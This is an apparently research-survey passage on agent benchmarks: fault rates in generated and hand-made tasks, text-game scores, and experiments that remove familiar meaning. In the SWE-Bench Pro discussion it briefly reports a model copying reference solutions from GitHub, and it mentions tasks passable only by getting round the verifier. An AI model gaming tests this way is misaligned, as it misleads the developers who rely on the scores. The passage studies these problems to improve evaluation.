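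## How many failures on generated tasks are the environment's fault?

An agent that fails a task in every attempt may lack the necessary ability, or the task may be impossible, and the score is the same in both cases. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a composable generator meant for training, like CompoWorld. Its developers tried to tell the two cases apart for several thousand automatically generated office tasks by having an agent diagnose every task that their own model never solved.

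### Parts that have to fit together

LegoEnv builds each task from four kinds of part:

- A server is an application, such as a wiki or an accounting program, which a coding agent has turned into a set of tools by reading its open-source code.
- Data comes from a public dataset and fills the applications with records.
- An intent is one change that the agent must make or avoid, such as creating an invoice.
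- A rule is a business policy that decides which records the agent should act on. Its text sits somewhere in the world, for example in a policy document or an email, and the request only tells the agent where to look.

The Harlow Print task would need a payment system and a document store as servers, a table of invoices as data, "record a payment" as the intent, and the €2,000 approval threshold as the rule.

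The parts must meet four constraints. Each intent needs a tool that can carry it out. The rule's text needs an application that can hold it. The data must suit the rule; for example, a threshold needs a column of numbers. Finally, the rule must govern at least one intent, or the agent could ignore it.

Jiang and colleagues assembled 10,000 random combinations, and only 13–14% met all four constraints. When they removed the rule, all 10,000 passed. That result follows largely from the set-up, because the program drew only intents that the chosen applications could carry out, and the other three constraints all concern the rule. The rejection rates for individual constraints are more informative. In 71.5% of the combinations, no application could hold the rule in its chosen form. The data was unsuitable in 41–45%, and in 9.8% the rule did not apply to anything.

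Unrelated parts can be combined in any way, so a count like CompoWorld's 147 billion sets of services would probably be much smaller if the services in each set had to share a policy.

Random drawing wasted most attempts, so Jiang and colleagues started from real work. An agent turned public automation templates and operating procedures into 1,394 combinations. Swapping or adding parts produced 3,400 more.

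### What the admission checks miss

A builder agent turns each combination into a world, a request, a verifier and a reference solution. It also adds decoys, which are records that satisfy all but one clause of the rule. The verifier contains positive checks, for changes the agent must make, and negative checks, for things it must leave alone. LegoEnv admits the environment only if five conditions hold:

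1. At the start, every positive check fails and every negative check passes.
2. After the reference solution, every check passes.
3. For each positive check, removing some step of the reference solution makes it fail.
4. For each negative check, some state of the world would make it fail.
5. A reset restores the starting state.

These conditions are stricter than CompoWorld's, which require only a reference solution that works and passes. They rule out a verifier that passes an agent that does nothing, and one that no sequence of actions can satisfy. But they test the verifier against a reference solution written by the same builder, so they miss any mistake that appears in both. Suppose the verifier for the Harlow Print task requires the payment reference "HP-0417-A", which appears nowhere in the request or the world. If the reference solution includes it, the environment passes all five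 conditions, but any other agent would have to guess it.

The third condition ensures that every positive check depends on some step, but it doesn't ensure that every step has a check. If the task is to pay the invoice and notify the supplier, a verifier that checks only the payment still meets the condition, and it will pass an agent that never notifies anyone. *Screen2Bench* (2026), a method for building tasks from screen recordings, uses a stricter test that removes each action from the reference solution in turn and requires the verifier to reject what is left.

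### The 1,324 unsolved tasks

LegoEnv admitted 4,662 environments in the round that Jiang and colleagues audited. A teacher model, whose successful runs are used to train other models, attempted each environment eight times and solved 71.6% of them at least once. For each of the other 1,324, a diagnosis agent then read the reference solution and all eight failed attempts.

| Diagnosis | Tasks | Share of unsolved | Share of all |
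|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier demands something that neither the request nor the rule asks for | 695 | 52% | 15% |
| A record, column or tool is missing or inconsistent | 302 | 23% | 6% |
| The task is sound but the teacher cannot solve it | 327 | 25% | 7% |

In one faulty task, the request allowed a separate log of building work for each of four properties, but the verifier required all four names in one document, so an agent that wrote four correct logs would fail.

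Jiang and colleagues repaired the 997 faulty environments and ran the teacher again, which raised the share of tasks solved to 88.3%. The teacher solved 777 of the repaired tasks, so most of the diagnoses were probably right. But it might have solved some of these tasks with eight more attempts and no repair, and a repair can make a verifier too lenient. Jiang and colleagues do not report rerunning unrepaired tasks for comparison. The teacher solved 48 of the remaining 220 repaired tasks at least once during later reinforcement learning, so at least those were hard but solvable.

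The 997 repairs had 33 root causes. The most common were a missing recipient or contact (144 repairs), missing records or fields (140), and a verifier that selected the wrong records or miscalculated (110). Only eight repairs involved the applications' tools.

Missing contacts, records and policy clauses together account for 330 repairs, a third of the total. These tasks depend on something that exists nowhere in the world, such as an email address the agent needs. Contradictions seem much rarer, with six repairs for mismatched identities between applications and two for conflicting statements of a policy. But the audit would have missed any contradiction that the teacher got past by luck, such as by picking the right one of two addresses.

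### The highest attainable score

Suppose a developer had used these 4,662 environments as a test without repairing them, and no agent could pass the 997 faulty ones. A perfect agent would then score

1 − 997/4,662 ≈ 79%

More generally, if a share f of the tasks is impossible and the agent solves a share p of the rest, its score is (1 − f)p. At LegoEnv's fault rate, an agent that solves 30% of the possible tasks scores 24%, one that solves 60% scores 47%, and one that solves 90% scores 71%. The test underestimates stronger agents by more (19 points for the strongest and 6 for the weakest), which shrinks the gaps between agents but doesn't change their ranking.

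The faults distort estimates of difficulty even more. The teacher left 1,324 tasks unsolved, or 28% of the total, but only 327 of those were sound, or 9% of the 3,665 sound tasks. Treating every unsolved task as a limit of the model's ability would therefore overstate the number of limits about fourfold. Discarding every unsolved task would avoid this error, but it would also remove the 327 hard tasks that a test of long-horizon reasoning most needs.

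However, an agent can sometimes pass a faulty task. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of 731 programming tasks from real software projects, and about 30% of them are broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 70%, but the best had reached 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too weak, so an incomplete fix can pass.

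Agents may also find the answer elsewhere. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those passes held up once GitHub was blocked. A freshly generated task has no published solution to copy, and the teacher had already failed each of LegoEnv's 997 faulty tasks eight times. The ceiling of 79% is therefore more realistic for LegoEnv than 70% was for SWE-Bench Pro.

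### Limits of the audit

The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, is a fairly small model that scored 37.6% on AutomationBench, against 51.2% for the strongest model Jiang and colleagues ran. A stronger teacher would probably have solved some of the 327 sound tasks, and might have guessed a few of the hidden requirements. The audit also did not cover the 3,338 tasks the teacher solved. The verifiers for some of those tasks may reject most good answers, or accept bad ones.

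An agent also made the diagnoses. In a separate trial on 100 unsolved environments, a diagnosis agent repaired 68. Only 51 of those repairs passed a review, and the teacher then solved 44. The split between verifier faults and faulty content is also uncertain. A later analysis moved 233 of the 997 repairs from one category to the other, though this doesn't change the total.

All the tasks are English-language business tasks, and the audit covers one round of repair. LegoEnv is also a training corpus, and its builders can tolerate more faults than the builders of a test can. An impossible task counts against every agent in a test, but in training it only wastes computing time, because it produces no successful run to add to the supervised training data.

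### What LegoEnv adds in training

LegoEnv's training results are good, but like CompoWorld's, they do not show that the environments would make a fair test. After training on the teacher's successful runs, Qwen3.6-27B improved from 16.0% to 32.0% on AutomationBench, and the weaker Qwen3.5-27B improved from 3.2% to 23.2%. Qwen3.6-27B reached 29.5% after training on 2,229 runs from LegoEnv's environments, compared with 21.5% after training on the same number from the best of four other generators. Reinforcement learning with the verifiers as the reward raised the teacher's own score from 37.6% to 40.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

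The two models that learnt from the teacher's runs also became five to eight points worse at declining tool calls they should not make. Jiang and colleagues explain that every LegoEnv task requires at least one change, so nothing rewards an agent for declining. A test made of such tasks could not show whether an agent knows when to stop and ask, as it might need to in version C of the Harlow Print task.

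In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced one kind of real part in each set of environments with a generated one. In one set, a model wrote the data from the column names and types, without seeing real rows. In another, a model wrote the intents from a list of what each application could do, without seeing the real procedures. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B on 885 successful runs from each set. The table shows the resulting scores on AutomationBench, MCP-Mark (which tests work with five outside services) and BFCL v4 (which tests tool calls). The spreads are standard deviations over four evaluations.

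| Parts | AutomationBench | MCP-Mark | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 30.3 ± 0.7 | 54.9 ± 2.7 | 66.3 ± 0.4 |
| Generated data | 28.0 ± 0.9 | 51.2 ± 2.8 | 65.2 ± 0.4 |
| Generated intents | 27.3 ± 0.5 | 52.4 ± 2.5 | 65.9 ± 0.9 |

Real parts led on all three benchmarks, though several of the gaps are about as large as the spread. Each row comes from a single training run, so the spreads do not show how much results would vary between runs.

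Even if the advantage exists, real procedures may help mainly because people do a wider range of things than a model invents, rather than because of coherence. The 885 runs with real parts came from 859 environments, compared with 759 and 748 for the generated sets. The generated intents were also less varied. Out of 3,471 intents, those that simply create a record rose from 51 to 371, while replies and updates to helpdesk tickets fell from 302 to 34.

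### Fault rates in benchmarks that people made

A fault rate of 21% is evidence against generators only if hand-written tasks have fewer faults. The closest comparison is WebArena, whose tasks were written by hand. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports a review of the 229 of WebArena's 684 tasks that three agents had all failed. About 134 were faulty, or 20% of the whole set, which would limit scores to around 80%, almost exactly LegoEnv's ceiling. The faults are similar too. For example, some verifiers required an exact match with the reference answer, although nobody had told the agent to return only the answer.

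More careful review has not prevented such faults. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, went through human review and attempts to cheat its tests before release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found 28 tasks that needed repair. In 43% of these, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since release. A generated world that contains all its own services avoids this problem.

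SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks, each of which passed a review by three experts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that one model did not solve consistently. It found material faults in 59.4% of them, or 16% of the full set.

| Benchmark | Origin of the tasks | Faulty tasks found | Share of all tasks |
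|---|---|---|---|
| LegoEnv, before repair | Generator | 997 of 4,662 | 21% |
| WebArena | Written by people | 134 of 684 | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Written by people | 28 of 89 | 31% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software projects, screened by experts | 82 of 500 | 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software projects | 200 to 249 of 731 | 27–34% |

The last two benchmarks are not strictly hand-authored, because programmers wrote the original code and tests for their own projects. For LegoEnv, WebArena and SWE-bench Verified, reviewers looked only at tasks that agents tended to fail, while Buchanan and colleagues reviewed all 89 tasks. What counts as a fault also varies. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, but for 223 of them the only task-specific change was to the grading files.

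These differences make it impossible to say whether LegoEnv's rate is better or worse than a typical hand-made benchmark's. But the rates are close enough that faults alone give little reason to expect a well-checked generator to underestimate agents more than hand-made benchmarks do.

### From faulty tasks to lost points

Buchanan and colleagues directly measured how much faults lower scores by running 19 agents on both the original and the repaired version of Terminal-Bench. If the 28 faulty tasks had been impossible before repair and no harder than the others afterwards, an agent that scored 60% on the original would have scored about 88% on the repaired version. The line they fitted to their results predicts 64.5% for that agent. Agents must therefore have passed some of the faulty tasks already, or still failed many of them after repair. Both are plausible, since 19 of the 28 were hard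 tasks.

Some agents gained more than ten points, while the two weakest lost accuracy. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 and no agent moving more than three places. Small differences between the top agents are less reliable. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests.

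In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed failed runs instead of counting faulty tasks. They examined 150 failures from five benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, and judged that 15.3% were not the agent's fault (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). In most of these, the verifier had rejected a correct result.

LegoEnv's published figures allow a rough comparison with the five benchmarks. The teacher failed 7,976 attempts on the 997 faulty tasks and 2,616 on the 327 hard ones. It failed each of the other 3,338 tasks between zero and seven times, so faulty tasks caused between 23% and 75% of its failures. Even the lower figure is slightly above the range for the five benchmarks, though the agents, tasks and methods of review were different.

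Some collections of environments do better. *ProbeAgent* (2026) classifies 95% of 940 failures in its own corpus as substantive, although a manual check of 20 environments found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

The share also rises steeply when only tasks that nobody solves are counted. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 such tasks, submitted for the next Terminal-Bench, in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* No agent had passed any of them honestly. The reference solution failed in 14, infrastructure caused most of the failures in eight, and four could be passed only by getting round the verifier. Another 21 had too little evidence to judge. They certified the remaining 78 as unsolved, but only checked that the reference solution passed and that there was no sign of the other problems. Like LegoEnv's admission conditions, that screen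 can miss a verifier with an unstated requirement, so the number of faulty tasks may be higher.

### When faults raise the score

These audits examine only failures, so they miss tasks that agents pass without doing the work. *Veritas* (2026) reports tests in which official verifiers were given deliberately wrong answers. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with hand-written checks, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed.

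Generated tasks can be much worse. In one comparison in *Screen2Bench*, 40 of the 46 tasks built by a baseline method did not work, and 32 of those had checks that accepted a wrong execution. With the stricter method, only three of 40 tasks did not work. Faults in carelessly generated tasks may therefore be enough on their own to inflate agents' scores.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out for one agent but not for another. Suppose 21% of a test's tasks are impossible, every agent passes another 9% whatever it does, and the remaining 70% are sound. An agent that solves 30% of the sound tasks would score 30%, so a developer who checked the test against that agent would find nothing wrong. An agent that solves 90% of them would score only 72%.

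## Do agents score lower on generated tasks or on hand-authored ones?

In the most direct comparison, which comes from text games, agents score lower on hand-authored tasks. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 122 games, some synthetic and some written by people. In the paper's revised 2026 version, the best models come close to full marks on the synthetic games but score less than 25% on the human-written ones within 100 steps. At first sight, this is the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of coherence in generated worlds held agents back.

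### Synthetic games and published adventures

Of the 122 games, 68 belong to four synthetic families that researchers built for training agents. In TextWorld, which generates chained quests, the player finds and prepares the ingredients for a recipe. TextWorldExpress is a faster version with a wider range of short games. The tasks in ALFWorld are household chores, such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge, and those in ScienceWorld are experiments from primary school lessons, such as melting lead.

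The other 54 are text adventures that people wrote for others to enjoy. They run on Jericho, software introduced in *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) to let agents play such games. Many have the kind of coherence that composed tasks lack. In 9:05, the player wakes up muddy and exhausted, and an angry phone call explains that an important presentation was due to start at nine. In the horror story Anchorhead, some hints become useful only long after the player reads them.

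Cui and colleagues used the same short prompt to tell every model to get the highest possible score and give one brief command per turn. They converted each game's points into a percentage of the maximum. The table shows how Claude Fable 5 did in a single run of each game and the average length of a walkthrough, the game's reference solution.

| Family | Games | Average walkthrough (steps) | Claude Fable 5, 100 steps |
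|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 13.7 | 100% |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33.1 | 100% |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | 100% |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 | 93.3% |
| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 | 22.8% |

This is hard to reconcile with a simple form of the underestimation hypothesis. Stories, familiar objects and repeated hints should have helped agents on Jericho, yet the score is about 70 points lower than on the hardest synthetic family. But the two groups of games differ in much more than coherence.

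### How much the step budget explains

A limit of 100 steps is generous for the synthetic games. In TextWorld, it is about seven times the length of the walkthrough. For Jericho, the limit is far too low. The table understates this problem because its average of 87.2 steps seems to count each game only up to the limit. The solution lengths that Hausknecht and colleagues published for the same 54 games range from 17 to 1,264 steps and average about 239, or 87 if each game is capped at 100 steps.

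On Jericho, even a player who follows the walkthrough has only 58.2% of the points after 100 steps, so Cui and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 for 500 steps, five times per game.

| Steps | Walkthrough | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra as a share of the walkthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 24.9% | 43% |
| 500 | 95.8% | 66.9% | 70% |

At 100 steps, GPT-6 Astra falls 75 points short of a full score, and someone following the walkthrough would also miss 42 of those points. The step budget therefore accounts for more than half of the shortfall. At 500 steps, the agent falls 33 points short and the walkthrough only four, so the budget accounts for little of the remaining shortfall. However, the walkthrough is a demanding standard, because its author already knew the answers, while an agent has to use steps to explore. The prompt also didn't mention the budget, so the agent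 had no reason to hurry.

In 20 of the 54 games, the walkthrough earns full marks within 100 steps. GPT-6 Astra averages 98% on these games at 500 steps, but only 49% on the other 34, where the walkthrough averages 93%. The 20 short games take 64 steps to solve on average, so a budget of 500 is about eight times what they require, close to TextWorld's ratio of seven. With a similar surplus of steps, GPT-6 Astra does about as well on short human-written games as other leading models do on TextWorld. Human authorship alone therefore does not seem to make a game hard for the strongest agents. Claude Opus 5.5 averages 81% on the short games and 43% on the rest, so it has more trouble than GPT-6 Astra even when the solution is short.

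### Strange rules and remembered walkthroughs

Solution length doesn't explain everything, though. Sorcerer's solution has 254 steps and Adventure's has 277, yet GPT-6 Astra scores 10% on Sorcerer and 89% on Adventure.

In Sorcerer, the player has to cast spells with invented names and learn what they do by playing. Hausknecht and colleagues put it in their hardest group, 13 games that they say challenge even skilled human players. GPT-6 Astra averages 28% on this group after 500 steps, compared with 84% for the walkthrough. Many Jericho games also require the player to talk to characters, find a light source before entering dark areas, or decide which objects to carry. An agent would find these tasks difficult in any world, coherent or not. Cui and colleagues report no human scores, so this comparison doesn't show how far a first-time player would get in 500 steps.

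Familiar meaning sometimes helps agents. Cui and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, with the built-in hints switched off, on Break-In, a less documented game outside their test in which a cockerel guards a chicken coop. At step 177, the agent connected a red hat with a rooster's red comb. It put the hat on at step 217, and the cockerel let it into the coop at step 231. An agent could not have made this connection if the generator had called the objects "item12" and "guard3". This is one episode in one game, but it is an example of the help that composed tasks remove, according to the underestimation hypothesis.

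Models can also remember published games, which is an advantage unrelated to coherence. On the first step of Zork I, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary includes the words "I know the classic walkthrough". An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned a grue, a monster from the Zork games, before the game had referred to one. According to Cui and colleagues, earlier models would start a remembered sequence and then get stuck in loops after the first death or surprise, whereas GPT-6 Astra recovers and finishes the sequence.

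Models would probably score lower on new adventures of the same length and style, so memory makes the gap between synthetic and human-written games look smaller than it is. It also weakens the comparison of short games, since some of that 98% may be recall. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by using newly written text games whose hidden rules an agent has to discover by playing. Models may also have practiced on synthetic games, because researchers use those families for training, and this would widen the gap.

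### How synthetic are the synthetic games?

TALES provides less evidence about composable generators than its division into synthetic and human-written games suggests. Nine of the 16 TextWorldExpress games are versions of Simon Says, in which the agent repeats up to 100 commands, sometimes from a list shown only at the start. These games test attention and memory, but their worlds contain almost nothing that could be coherent or incoherent.

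ScienceWorld's world is fairly sensible, in that its objects have their usual meanings and its events have physical causes. For example, lead is in a pot in the workshop, heat melts it, and the agent can use the kitchen oven or the workshop's blast furnace for heating. ALFWorld's chores also take place among ordinary household things. Of the four families, TextWorld comes closest to the output of a composable generator, but even its hardest game here has only 12 locations and a recipe with three ingredients.

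The leading models have perfect scores on TextWorld and could not score higher on a coherent version, so TextWorld cannot be underestimating them. This reasoning does not apply to harder generated tests, where agents still have room to improve. In the generated text world of *AgentOdyssey* (2026), for example, GPT-5 reached a main-quest score of only 3 even with its whole history in view. Without memory it scored 0, so a generated world can require an agent to use what it learnt earlier.

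The set-up of a test can also change its scores as much as a missing story might. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 18% on TextWorld with Cui and colleagues' plain prompt and 39% when the prompt listed every valid command at each step. The way models send commands had a larger effect. When several recent Claude models had to type a command as plain text, they often went on to invent the game's reply. This cut Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 38.9% to 5.3% in the games that Cui and colleagues compared. They solved the problem by giving those models a tool for submitting one command at a time. If a generated test uses such a tool and a hand-authored test doesn't, a developer comparing them could easily mistake the tool's effect for an effect of coherence.

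### Good rankings from easy games

The leading models do much worse in Jericho than their scores on the synthetic games suggest, but the synthetic games still provide information about which models are better. Cui and colleagues ran seven models on Jericho for 300 steps instead of 100 and measured how much each one gained. They then looked for behaviour in the synthetic games that would have predicted those gains.

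The best predictor of a model's later gain on Jericho was whether it still encountered new situations late in a run, measured by comparing the variety of what the game showed it in steps 71 to 100 with the variety in steps 1 to 30. The rank correlation was 0.93, which for seven models means the predicted and actual orders differ by the equivalent of two swaps between neighbours. Another good predictor was how often a model got stuck for at least 15 steps and then made progress again, with a correlation of 0.92. Models that kept repeating failed commands gained less from the extra steps, with a correlation of −0.82.

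These predictors make sense, because extra steps help only an agent that is still finding things out. However, the evidence comes from one run per game, and the researchers compared several predictors on the same seven models, so the best one will probably predict less well on new models. The result also concerns gains from a longer budget, not the scores themselves.

In the published results of the ten best models, the average score over the 68 synthetic games has a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the Jericho score. This is surprisingly high, given that all ten models score between 92% and 98% on the synthetic games. A developer could have used those games to pick a strong model for Jericho, but would have been badly wrong about how much of Jericho it could complete.

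The order lower in the table can also be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 averages 31% on the synthetic games, behind GPT-4o mini at 38%, but scores three times as much on Jericho, 5.4% to 1.8%. A reversal between two old or small models doesn't seriously weaken the general pattern, but it shows that a developer should not rely on that pattern to compare two particular models.

### Worlds with rules but no story

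TALES compares simple generated games with difficult hand-authored ones. Other tests use abstract worlds that are inherently difficult, and some include human players, who lose familiar context just as the agents do.

Luo and colleagues use two other worlds in UltraHorizon, the benchmark that varies the number of hidden rules on a grid. In one, the agent enters pairs of letter sequences and has to work out the five rules that transform them. In the other, it breeds alien organisms with three copies of each gene and has to discover how they inherit their size, colour and shell. The rules are consistent, but outside knowledge helps little and could even mislead the agent, since most animals on Earth have two copies of each gene.

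Thirty-three people averaged 26.5 out of 100 across the three worlds, while the best of five models averaged 14.3. Neither group had a story to help it. The gap could mean that agents depend more than people do on familiar context, as the underestimation hypothesis would predict. It could equally mean that the agents were worse at running experiments or keeping track of results, and would trail people by the same margin in a familiar setting such as an office. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give both groups a coherent version of the same problems. The models date from 2025, and they had either a fixed number of experiments or permission to stop when they liked, whereas people explored until they felt confident.

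A newer comparison found the opposite. In *FM-Bench* (2026), a management game that spans 20 simulated years, Claude Fable 5 finished 16 points ahead of the best of six first-time human players. Four of the six didn't reach the end. The human players' mistakes included leaving cash unused, which hurt them only seasons later, so the game requires long-term planning. The result is weak evidence about skilled players because all six were beginners, but it rules out any general claim that people beat agents in long simulated tasks.

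People design the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the games have no story or instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. According to *VISTA* (2026), the levels of a game share the same basic mechanics while adding new objects or constraints, so the agent needs what it learnt on earlier levels to play later ones. The earlier levels therefore provide cross-environment clues, even though nothing in the game's world explains them.

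The scores need careful reading, because *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency as well as success. If a person completes a level in 10 actions and an agent takes 100, the agent gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. An agent that completes every level with twice as many actions as a person scores only 25%. Later levels also count for more. According to the formula in *Schema* (2026), level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An agent that matches human efficiency on the first four levels of an eight-level game and then gets stuck therefore scores

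(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 10/36 ≈ 28%

The same agent would score 50% on a test that simply counted levels. A developer cannot tell which kind of world suits agents better by comparing either number with a Jericho percentage.

The selection of games also affects scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so low scores on it are partly a result of that choice. Some of the difficulty may also come from seeing and reasoning about space. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games as closely as possible with short strings of text instead of grids, and people lost their advantage in the number of steps. This is only a rough test, because the text versions could not preserve all of the original puzzles, but it suggests that some hand-made games are hard for agents because of how they present information.

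### Messy tasks and paid work

Software tasks allow a comparison in which researchers can at least control for length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, from the research organisation METR, define a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to complete it. They model an agent's chance of success as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The agent's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time.

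They also scored their longer tasks on 16 factors that make work "messy", such as limited resources, novelty or an environment that changes mid-task. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs, they noticed that agents had trouble when they had no feedback on whether their solution was right, and often failed to look for information they needed. For example, agents working with an unfamiliar programming interface typically guessed how it worked and opened the manual only after an error.

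This comparison is relevant to generated tasks because they tend to be tidy, although people designed the tasks being compared. The request in a composed task often specifies what is missing, the records change only if the agent changes them, and a program can check the result. If agents are weaker on messy work of the same length, scores on tidy generated tasks will overstate how well they do that work. Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks, so tidy tests could still track progress even if their scores are too high.

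Matching tasks by how long they take humans does not fully match their difficulty, however. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. They found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are only a little harder for AI systems than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises much faster beyond 30 minutes. Two sets of tasks that both average an hour could therefore differ in difficulty if one has a wider spread of lengths.

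Another METR experiment shows how much a shared history can help people who already know it. Kwa and colleagues asked outside contractors to fix a small number of problems in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. An agent entering a coherent office for the first time is in a similar position to the contractors. The office may have years of useful history, but the agent has to find and understand it within its step budget. Coherence may therefore help a newcomer less than hypothesized.

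*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Scores are low partly because a finished project still fails if the professional's is better. The index has no generated version with the same requirements, so it cannot show whether coherence raises or lowers scores. The best score also rose sixteenfold in about a year, so a comparison between generated tasks and real work can easily mislead if the two scores come from models released at different times.

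## What happens when only the coherence is changed?

TALES compares games that differ in length, authorship and difficulty as well as coherence, so it cannot isolate the effect of coherence. An experiment can do this by keeping a task's logic and changing only what the names mean, the order of the text, or how the task connects to the world around it. Removing familiar meaning makes tasks harder for people and for most language models, as the underestimation hypothesis predicts, although it now affects the best models little. But surrounding a task with coherent text or relevant messages has also made it harder, which suggests that isolated tasks can overestimate agents' abilities.

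### A game without familiar objects

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a small browser game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink enemy. They then redrew the graphics in several ways, keeping the layout, the rules and the shortest route the same. They recruited 120 people for each version, let each person play only once, and told nobody the goal.

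| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Meanings reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual hints about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

These versions remove only the third strand of coherence, content that fits what the player already knows. When the key looked like a key, nearly everyone fetched it before going to the door. When it was a plain block, only 42 of the 120 players reached it before the door. Players who couldn't guess the goal from the pictures had to explore and visited more than twice as many different game states.

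Misleading pictures slowed people down more than meaningless ones. In the reversed version, coins and ice cream killed the player and fire served as a ladder, and people took almost two minutes longer than with plain blocks. A generated record that uses familiar words in ways that contradict common sense may likewise do more harm than one that uses arbitrary codes.

Even the 20 minutes in the last row may understate the difficulty, because many people gave up. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep players from quitting.

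They also compared people with a reinforcement learning agent on a simpler game. Forty people played each of two versions, taking about 3,000 actions with familiar graphics and about 6,500 without. The agent, which started with no knowledge of the world, took about four million actions on both. Removing familiar meaning only hurts players who could have used it. Language models have learnt from human writing, so in this respect they should be more like the human players than the agent.

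The experiment measured speed more than success, but a player who is too slow will fail if there is a step budget. With a limit of 5,000 actions, a typical player would finish the familiar version of the simpler game but not the other version.

Composable generators seldom remove this much meaning. CompoWorld's tasks still contain emails, calendars and weather forecasts, and an agent can guess what each is for. The effect on human players is therefore closer to the largest loss to expect from removing meaning in a generated office than to a typical one.

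### Planning problems with scrambled names

Researchers have tested language models in a similar way with Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a robot must stack blocks in a given order. The robot can pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks, but it can only move a block with nothing on top. Mystery Blocksworld, a variant from a collection of planning tests called PlanBench, keeps the rules but renames everything. *AlgoPilot* (2026) gives "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" as examples of the new names. The model still receives a full description of when each action is possible and what it changes, so the renamed problem has the same solution.

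Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times. They kept the original names of actions and relations the first time, then replaced a quarter, half, three quarters and finally all of them with meaningless ones. The model solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 of the problems, respectively. It never refused to try, but it produced more actions that were malformed or impossible at that point in the plan.

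The fall from 67.5% to 40% is large, but each figure comes from only 40 problems. Their 95% confidence intervals, 52–80% and 26–55%, overlap slightly. The problems were also short, with solutions of at most ten actions.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used many more tasks, including much harder ones. They generated 360 new tasks in eight areas, such as Blocksworld, delivery by truck and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and made a copy of each task with the names replaced by random strings. A program checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

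| Model | Ordinary names | Random names | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Even with random names, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved almost as many tasks as the strongest conventional planning program, which solved 234 and is unaffected by names. Some early language models couldn't solve any renamed tasks.

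Across all 360 tasks, a test with random names would underestimate GPT-5 by 15 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by four. The loss doesn't depend only on how good a model is. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score almost the same with ordinary names, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scores far higher with random ones. Removing familiar meaning can therefore lower models' scores and change how they compare.

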